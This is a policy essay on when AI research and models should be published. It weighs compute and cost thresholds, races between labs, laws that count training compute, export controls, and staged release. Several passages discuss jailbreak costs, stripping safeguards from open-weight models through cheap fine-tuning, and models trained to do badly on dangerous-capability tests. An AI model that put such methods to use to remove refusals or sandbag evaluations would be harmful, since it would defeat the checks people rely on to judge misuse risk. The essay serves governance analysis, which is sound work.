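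Restrictions on one model can also shift compute to others. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Within a week, the number of chips its researchers assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by another 59%. About 85% of those chips went to other models. The restriction was about where Astra could run, so this shift doesn't mean it failed, but a monitor who wanted to slow a laboratory down would have to track all of its chips.

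The argument also holds only for a limited time, because the recipe stays public while more actors become able to use it. On the earlier estimates, a company with $10 million could match a 2026 frontier training run within about one and a half to three years. By then the recipe will be out of date, and the company could have downloaded an equally good model. The danger from a costly recipe therefore probably lies in its first year or two, when only a handful of actors can use it.

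### Costly recipes and the race between them

Those few actors include the ones that could do the most with a better model. A laboratory just behind the leader and a state with a military programme both have the chips and staff to use a recipe at once. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring outsized rewards when a model's value lies in beating an opponent, as in algorithmic trading or a court case. The same reasoning applies to a contest between armed forces. A recipe that closes a small gap could therefore matter more to a rival state than a large improvement would to a student.

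Shevlane and Dafoe use nuclear engineering to show how publication can favour attack. If scientists had published research on enriching uranium in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities. Neither would have become much better at protecting its own, because the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker. (They add that nuclear weapons can also deter, since an attacker has to fear retaliation.)

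Anthropic has behaved as though its methods would help its rivals. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The faster AI improves AI research, the more such information could matter. METR's team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests. It credited about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She is right to call the extrapolation naive, but if AI did improve that quickly, even a few months' advantage would be very valuable.

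The formula misses this danger because it counts only deliberate misuse, and a race can do damage that nobody intends, for example if a laboratory cuts short its safety tests to stay ahead. Shevlane and Dafoe leave military instability out of their framework on purpose. Suppose that publishing a recipe sped up a race and so raised the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.01 percentage points. That would add $100 million of expected harm, enough to reverse the favourable result for the closely watched recipe.

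Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and would probably make the same redactions even if it didn't fear a race. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rivals also find many methods themselves, as DeepSeek did for V3. If publication brings a discovery forward by only a few weeks, it can hardly change the course of a race.

A laboratory that expects its rivals to read about its methods gains a smaller lead from discovering them, so it has less incentive to race. This effect may be small, because laboratories also race for customers and investors. It would require every leading laboratory to publish, and a laboratory that published alone would give its lead away.

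The argument about a race between states and large laboratories seems the stronger one for the most expensive methods, because those are the actors who can use them. Its weak point is that rivals may already have the method, or would soon have it without the publication. Publishing a vague idea that five laboratories are already testing gives a rival little, but publishing proof that a method works at full scale saves it a very expensive test.

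### Cheap methods and the people who use them

Shevlane and Dafoe are the clearest source for the view that cheap methods are more dangerous than expensive ones. They warn against judging a release only by the most capable attacker. Governments can threaten a state with sanctions or prosecute a company, but it is much harder to deter an anonymous person in another country who uses a free tool.

Many of the harms are also hard to defend against, because they exploit ordinary social habits rather than faulty software. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a software flaw, which the maker can often fix within weeks and patch on every machine through an automatic update.

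Automatic detection is only a partial defense against fakes. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, which writes fake news articles, and a detector for them. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a free copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. To detect fake telephone calls, a company might have to monitor everyone's conversations, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms.

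Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote in 2020, before anyone could download a strong chatbot.

The main reply is that many users do not by themselves mean much harm, since a scam takes more than easily generated text. This reply fails for fake sexual images, because one person with a free tool can do irreversible harm to a classmate.

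### Rediscovery and the warning to defenders

Others argue that attackers will find cheap methods anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, who built Grover, took this view. They published the code and dataset, at first gave the larger models' weights only to researchers who emailed them, and released them to everyone some months later. They expected that malicious actors would easily build their own models and thought that studying the attack would help people prepare for it.

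Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, also supported openness, but his reasons changed. He first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he wrote that the dangers were real and were a reason for openness, because researchers need access to the tools to guard against those dangers. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who copied GPT-2, compared the release with the disclosure of software flaws, where researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

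This describes jailbreaks on a closed model well, since many of the ingredients are already on public forums and one company can repair the weakness for every user at once. The comparison with software fails when nobody can apply a repair centrally. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a 2003 case in which a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that no simple measure fully solved the problem short of giving up master keys. Open-weight models are more like these locks, because their developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

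The argument that publishing alerts defenders also depends on somebody then building a defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classifies the studies cited in 16 reviews of parts of the field, and counts 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Eleven of the 16 reviews cited more attacks than defences. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 in security conferences and journals, and close to even in AI ones.

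One reason he gives is that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks on many models without making the models worse. Another is that a university laboratory can demonstrate a weakness cheaply, while a repair may mean changing a company's whole system.

A count of papers doesn't show whether the defences work, and Zhang accepts that companies may use good ones without publishing them. He also doesn't think the numbers have to be equal. Part of his evidence favours publication, because researchers often test attacks under unusually easy conditions that make them look more severe than they are, so an attacker may gain less from a paper than its headline result suggests. But the warning to defenders is useful only if they can act on it. The argument that others would rediscover a method anyway is weak for the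 first method of removing safeguards, though strong for the hundredth.

### Concentration of power

If laboratories respond to these dangers by publishing less, they also keep the benefits to themselves. The formula doesn't account for this. Neither do Shevlane and Dafoe, who count only the effects on misuse but say that the general benefits of sharing might outweigh those effects.

A compute requirement already favours the largest companies. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in 2022 teams made up only of industry researchers trained about 81% of the most compute-intensive notable models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industrial laboratories working alone produced 16 and universities working alone produced one. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academics are less able to scrutinise models they can't train, and that some subjects will be neglected.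 A company has little reason to build a model for a tropical disease that affects people who can't pay, or for a language with few speakers.

Secrecy gives the largest companies a second advantage. Pilz and colleagues observe that better algorithms now spread mainly when employees change jobs. Some of these companies also design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outsiders do. When a new ability first appears, only the largest investors can offer it, perhaps without competition. They can use the early profits to grow, or build the model into products customers already depend on. Either could preserve their position after smaller companies catch up technically.

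Restricting a method to a few actors also creates a risk of misuse. The ten actors in the table include the leading laboratories and governments, and a method that only they have may help them against everyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which is necessary for holding the laboratories to account. Evaluators embedded in laboratories can provide part of this visibility, but METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed.

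Publishing a recipe does little to spread the benefits of AI if following it costs $190 million. It might spread them from one company to ten, which is some protection against a monopoly, but a university still could not afford to use the recipe. Publishing a model's weights does much more. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers studying it or related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Most of the researchers behind these papers could not have trained a large model from scratch.

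Released weights can strengthen a large company too. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies gain free testing, free improvements and recruits who already know their tools. A popular model can also set the standard for a whole field before competing designs develop. Universities can take part, but on subjects and with methods that a company has chosen. This is still much better for them than having no access, but the risk of misuse remains because fraudsters can get the same weights.

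### What limits researchers

All four positions assume that compute strongly affects who can use research. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed people working on AI in the United States in 2022. They received 410 complete responses, about two thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial responses.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
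| Very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if their budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

Researchers also said they rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. About 43% had never rejected a project because they had too little compute. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive projects.

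Two teams that use the same number of chip-hours may perform very different numbers of operations. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and found that teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. At that ratio, an hour on the less powerful hardware does about a fifth of the work.

People also choose projects that fit the compute they have. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues that they deliberately picked work that compute did not block, and had several lifetimes' worth of it. The answers show that a researcher without many chips can find plenty to do, but not that such a researcher could follow a frontier recipe. Respondents who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, especially the academics among them. Most of the answers also predate the release of ChatGPT, when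 far fewer people trained or studied very large models.

The survey suggests that lack of skill has kept more people from misusing published methods than lack of compute has, at least where the methods need little compute. Fraudsters have less training than professional AI researchers, and even the researchers named talent as their greatest need.

### When AI agents supply the skill

That skill barrier is now falling, because AI agents can write code and run experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. It described its system as an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

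OpenAI sells these agents but also reports their limits. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. A person who can't tell a good result from a bad one would get less from such an agent than OpenAI's researchers do.

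Outsiders have access to similar help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR evaluation of publicly available models, found that they are quickly getting better at the work that goes into AI research. Companies train their best models to refuse harmful requests, but a request to adapt an open-weight model or set up a training run looks like ordinary engineering. An attacker whose request does look suspicious can instead remove the refusals from an open-weight agent that is a few months behind the frontier.

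This kind of skill requires compute. In August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, and the top 10% used more than $7,000. By November the top users were spending up to $23,000 a day. The table shows how long the earlier budgets would last.

| Budget | At $600 a day | At $7,000 a day | At $23,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 17 days | A day and a half | Under half a day |
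| $1 million | Over four years | 143 days | 43 days |

An individual can therefore afford a competent assistant for a couple of weeks, which is plenty of time to remove a model's safeguards. The price of a given level of ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued, a day of agent work that costs $600 now would cost about $46 in a year, and $10,000 would buy more than 200 days of it.

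Training a large model is another matter. The formula that Tadepalli uses for progress in software, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that a group has a tenth of a leading laboratory's research labour and a thousandth of its compute for experiments. It advances at

0.1^0.55 × 0.001^0.45 ≈ 0.28 × 0.045 ≈ 1.3%

of the laboratory's speed. If agents raised its labour to the laboratory's level, the first factor would become 1 and the group would reach 4.5%. To keep up with a thousandth of the compute, it would need about 285 times the laboratory's labour, and the agents to supply that would take a great deal of compute themselves. The formula may also be too generous in letting labour replace compute without limit.

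The laboratories' experience also suggests that compute is becoming the main limit on who can use methods that need large runs. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. When he accounts for this, the share of the speed-up that he credits to AI falls from METR's 80% to under half. OpenAI says that compute limits progress in its own work too, and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

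Agents also change how much a publication adds, because they make cheap methods easier both to use and to find. FAR.AI's program already needed only about $58 of computing to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model. Suppose agents doubled the share of individuals who would misuse the published jailbreak in the first table, from 2% to 4%, and raised the share who would find and use it unaided from 1.5% to 3.8%. Total harm from individuals would double to $4 million, but the part due to publication would fall from $500,000 to $200,000, so keeping the jailbreak secret would prevent less harm.

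The opposite is true of costly methods. An agent can suggest a new way to train a model, but somebody still has to pay about $19 million to test it at 10^25 FLOP. As ideas become easier to generate and tests stay expensive, a laboratory that publishes the result of a large test gives its rivals information that agents can't supply. This strengthens the argument about the race and makes a single sentence reporting that a method works at scale one of the more valuable things a laboratory can publish.

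AI agents can't provide compute, private records or unpublished laboratory measurements, and they can't complete a bank transfer when the bank's staff have frozen the account. For methods that need little compute, missing data and safeguards such as frozen accounts will be the remaining barriers.

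## Do publishers and governments take resource requirements into account?

The largest laboratories publish little about how they train their best models. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what they guard most closely. Anthropic showed the evaluators its figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute it spent on each, scores of unreleased models and its own forecasts. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company then redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

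METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But when the two disagree, outsiders can't fully judge who is right without seeing the private evidence. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

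Anthropic removed nothing from another review, although it could have vetoed or redacted it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger of models acting against people's wishes. This review was lighter and relied on one internal document, so there was less to remove. Still, the contrast suggests that Anthropic guards details of how it improves its models more closely than criticism of their safety.

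### Safety or trade secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some information because it could help malicious actors and some because it is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The second category covers training recipes.

Commercial worries also came up when the laboratories negotiated with outside reviewers. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) relays a claim by two sources that Anthropic and OpenAI feared reviewers would carry secrets to rivals. One idea was to ban reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said that reviewers it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports.

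A fraudster can't use a recipe that costs $190 million to follow, so keeping it secret can only hold back rival laboratories and states. A company would want to do that whether it was worried about a dangerous race or about its profits, so resource requirements can't be used to tell which motive matters more.

Safety and competitive motives conflict when a company decides how much to publish about its safety methods. If a rival copies a good method for monitoring AI agents, the world becomes safer but the inventor loses some advantage. A company that cared only about safety would describe such methods in enough detail for others to use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies read each other's public documents for practical help with monitoring and alignment training, but seldom find enough detail. They rely mainly on public documents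 because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.

This suggests that trade secrecy explains much of the silence, though detailed descriptions take time to write and could help someone evade the monitoring. Cotra, who works at METR, says that METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

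### What the laboratories do release

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the perplexity of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is another way of expressing its loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan responded in December by publishing a curve for Anthropic's models.

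The OpenAI data covers 13 models, which the company tested on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

An individual can do nothing harmful with these curves, because they contain no method. Even a rival laboratory can't place its own models on OpenAI's curve without the private test text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores for general ability, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported very different losses for them, presumably because the companies measured loss on different text.

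A rival learns that something made pretraining improve much faster in 2026, but that hint is useful only to an organisation with enough chips to look for the cause. Governments and the public probably gain more, since they had no such measurements before. Similarly, Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

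IT之家 reports that McCandlish accepted a competitive disadvantage in revealing that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP, because he thought the subject had become too important for secrecy. In all these cases, the companies released totals and results but kept their methods secret.

### What authors of attack papers withhold

Researchers who publish attacks also withhold some parts. Lermen and colleagues kept their altered weights, dataset and exact method private, while O'Brien and colleagues released models and code but not the dangerous text they had filtered out. Withholding a component can help only if it is hard to replace, so it makes sense to compare how hard each one is to replace.

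| Component | What it would cost someone else to replace | Value of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 | Under $2.50 | Almost none |
| Zhan and colleagues' training examples for GPT-4 | About $180 | Small |
| A new universal jailbreak for a well-defended closed model | More than 7 hours of an expert's time, or over $700 at $100 an hour | Considerable until the company repairs the weakness |
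| A good collection of dangerous biology text | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time | The highest of the four |

The dollar figures understate the value of withholding the jailbreak, because a novice can't easily buy seven hours of skilled work. Reporting the jailbreak to the company first also lets it protect every user.

The 2025 author checklist for the NeurIPS conference asked how much compute experiments needed, so that other researchers could reproduce them. It also asked what safeguards accompanied the release of data or models at high risk of misuse. The checklist did not ask authors to estimate the resources that misuse would require. Its guidance mentioned making machine learning more efficient and accessible as one possible way to reduce harm, although greater efficiency also lets more attackers use a method.

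Conferences may also unintentionally favour attacks that require few resources. Zhang found that papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security and 3 to 1 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, two leading security conferences. At NeurIPS, defences were slightly ahead. He counted only papers that review articles had cited, so the ratios may differ for all the papers the conferences published. He attributes part of the excess to how few resources it takes to demonstrate an attack.

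Some AI laboratories' policies consider an attacker's resources, but they apply to models, not papers. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, and a higher one at models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. An editor could ask which of these groups a paper would help and how much they would still have to spend.

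### Laws that count training compute

Governments have used compute more directly, to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU and several American lawmakers set thresholds at round numbers of operations, which correspond to very different budgets.

| Rule | Training compute | Cost at nanochat's price | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | About $19 million | Regulators presume that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
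| President Biden's executive order, 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | About $190 million, or $190,000 | Developers had to report to the government |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | About $190 million | Developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
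| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | About $190 million | Similar duties for large developers |

These rules apply to almost nobody except states' suppliers and large laboratories. Reaching even the EU's threshold costs nearly twice the $10 million that a well-funded company might spend on one project. Only the American order's lower threshold for biology took into account that small models can be dangerous in that field. AlphaFold, trained with about 10^20 FLOP, would still have fallen far below it.

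*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that there is no agreed standard for counting the operations. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU counts the cumulative total, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The difference matters more now that laboratories rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

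Capable models can fall below compute thresholds. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just over half the EU's threshold. EU regulators can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but they have to notice it first. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the American thresholds, according to McCandlish. He said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, IT之家 reports.

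Anthropic called a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he thinks his company trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

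A fixed threshold also stops matching any particular level of danger as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 needs about 4 × 10^24 three years later. If they cut it sixfold a year, the model needs about 5 × 10^23. To keep covering that capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to training runs costing about $7 million in the first case or $900,000 in the second, which would mean regulating universities and small companies as well. If they only want to cover the leading models of the day, they can keep the threshold where it is or raise it.

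The rules do even less to cover people who alter a finished model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing the safeguards of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 600 million times less. Any fine-tuning threshold low enough to cover that would also cover student coursework.

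### Export rules for chips and technology

American chip controls restrict hardware, not finished models. They slow Chinese laboratories but don't limit a group that needs only a few chips. Puri notes that export controls don't cover the V100 or the Apple M2 Ultra, either of which could run much of what his simulated campaigns required.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. American export regulations have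 also long excluded published information.

Exempting public technology makes sense if what matters is whether people would have it anyway, since a licence can't take back a file that people have downloaded. But the exemption ignores the resources needed to use a method. Publication exempts a frontier recipe that only ten organisations could follow, just as it exempts a jailbreak. Before publication, a listed technique that takes few resources to use needs a licence even if foreign amateurs already know something similar.

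The draft controls could matter a good deal to people who rely on Chinese open weights. K3.1 Pro is already public, so the controls would not affect the copies people have. A future model would need a licence if its technology were on the list, and whether that delays the release depends on how simple the licensing is. Each decision would in effect cover every group at once, because a small company and a foreign army download the same file.

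### Lowering the line

If the present thresholds miss misuse that needs little compute, lawmakers might lower them. Puri tested this idea by estimating the compute that five ordinary business and research jobs require and comparing it with that of his simulated fraud and propaganda campaigns. The table converts his estimates into time on one H100 at nanochat's speed.

| Ordinary job | Compute | Time on one H100 |
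|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls for a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP | Under a second |
| Checking a day's email at a 1,000-person organisation for phishing | 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP | Up to 2 seconds |
| Recognising objects for four hours in a self-driving car | 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP | 22 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP | 4 to 38 minutes |
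| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP | 38 minutes to 6 hours |

Puri concludes that each job needs more compute than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt ordinary work. His own figures don't quite support that. For the propaganda campaign modelled on the Brexit bots, he assumes 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, from models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives

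50,000 × 50 × 2 × 2 billion = 10^16 FLOP

at the low end and 6 × 10^17 at the high end, or between 22 seconds and 22 minutes on one H100. The first two jobs in the table need less than this. His estimate for checking email also contains a slip, since 1,000 people with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would have 10 million tokens to check, and he used 800,000. Correcting it would bring that job up to about 10^16 FLOP.

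Elsewhere in the paper, Puri says the two sets of workloads overlap heavily. That fits the numbers better and still defeats the proposal, because no limit on compute would block a propaganda campaign while allowing a self-driving car to run for an afternoon. He also says the compute used in a single biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, though he counts a single token or spoken word as a piece.

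His test concerns the compute people use, while the laws count the compute that developers spend on training. Lawmakers could lower the training threshold without affecting call centres. A threshold of about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's, would cover an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and so would apply to developers who spend about $1.4 million on a run. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover the $43,000 models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to study a defence. In either case the duties would fall on the developer, and the scammer would keep using a copy from before the law changed.

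### What thresholds are good for

There is a strong case for compute thresholds if their purpose is to find new dangers early. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats them as a way to select models for closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, regulators can check it afterwards, and researchers with small budgets are exempt. Capability tests have none of these advantages because developers must build the model before anyone can test it.

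Abilities may also appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then accuracy jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an illusion created by scoring answers as right or wrong, while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Even if they are right, the jumps matter for safety in practice, because an attack that nearly works doesn't help someone trying to break into a network.

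It therefore makes sense to test the largest models first, and the results give others time to prepare. Open-weight models are about three months behind on general ability and six or seven months behind on hacking, so the warning is short, but a company can repair a lot of software in half a year.

Puri accepts that thresholds help against threats that grow with compute, such as mass surveillance and automated drone swarms, but objects that harm often doesn't depend on scale. The Brexit campaign involved about 65,000 posts, and somebody who designed a deadly pathogen would need to succeed only once. Thresholds can't help against a campaign like that, but they may help against the pathogen if the ability to design one first appears in a very large model rather than a specialised biological one.

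He suggests directly testing models of any size for dangerous abilities, but concedes that this is difficult. The tests go out of date, regulators would need considerable expertise, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

Some laboratories now propose using a measure between compute and capability, such as a model's loss. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's idea is that companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would also apply to a developer efficient enough to stay under a compute threshold, because loss measures the result of training rather than the compute used.

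*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two problems that Anthropic raised with a loss limit. Laboratories would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which can raise ability with almost no change in loss and brings alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and then move faster once the limit rose. A loss limit is voluntary, so it doesn't bind laboratories that don't join.

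### Interfaces, vetting and delay

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing a model and hiding it. The options in between hold back different actors.

| Option | Whom it mainly holds back | How an actor can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface only | Individuals and small groups, if breaking the safeguards costs more than they can spend | A jailbreak, many false accounts, or theft of the weights |
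| Interface access to sensitive abilities for approved users | Most criminals, and anyone without a credible reason | A false identity or a dishonest approved user |
| Weights for approved users | The same people, until somebody leaks the file | One copy on a public forum |
| Delayed release | Everyone who can't build or obtain an equal model in the meantime | Training one, or downloading a competitor's |

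An interface lets the developer fix weaknesses and close accounts, so it is most useful against actors with little money. How well it works depends on the safeguards behind it. An individual could afford a $58 jailbreak on one leading model but not a search costing more than $14,000 on another. States are harder to keep out, because they can pay for thousands of accounts, distil the model or steal it.

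Vetting people before giving them the weights works only as long as every one of them is careful. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 researchers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Meta's first LLaMA models leaked in about a week. Giving vetted users access through an interface is much safer than giving them the model itself, because a dishonest user can misuse the model but has no files to post. It also fits O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to let only trusted users reach the dangerous knowledge. But it disadvantages honest people who lack the right credentials, such as an independent security researcher or a scientist at a little-known university.

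How well delaying a model's release works depends most directly on resource requirements. GPT-2's staged release gained only about six months because two students had enough compute to copy the model. If a model costs $190 million to train, hardly anyone can copy it, so delay is much more effective, but only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

Delaying publication of an attack that needs few resources can't stop other people from finding it for long, but a month may be enough for the company to repair the weakness before everyone reads about it. Open-weight models that are already released won't get such a repair, so delaying publication of an attack on them is worthwhile only if it gives developers time to change models they haven't yet released.
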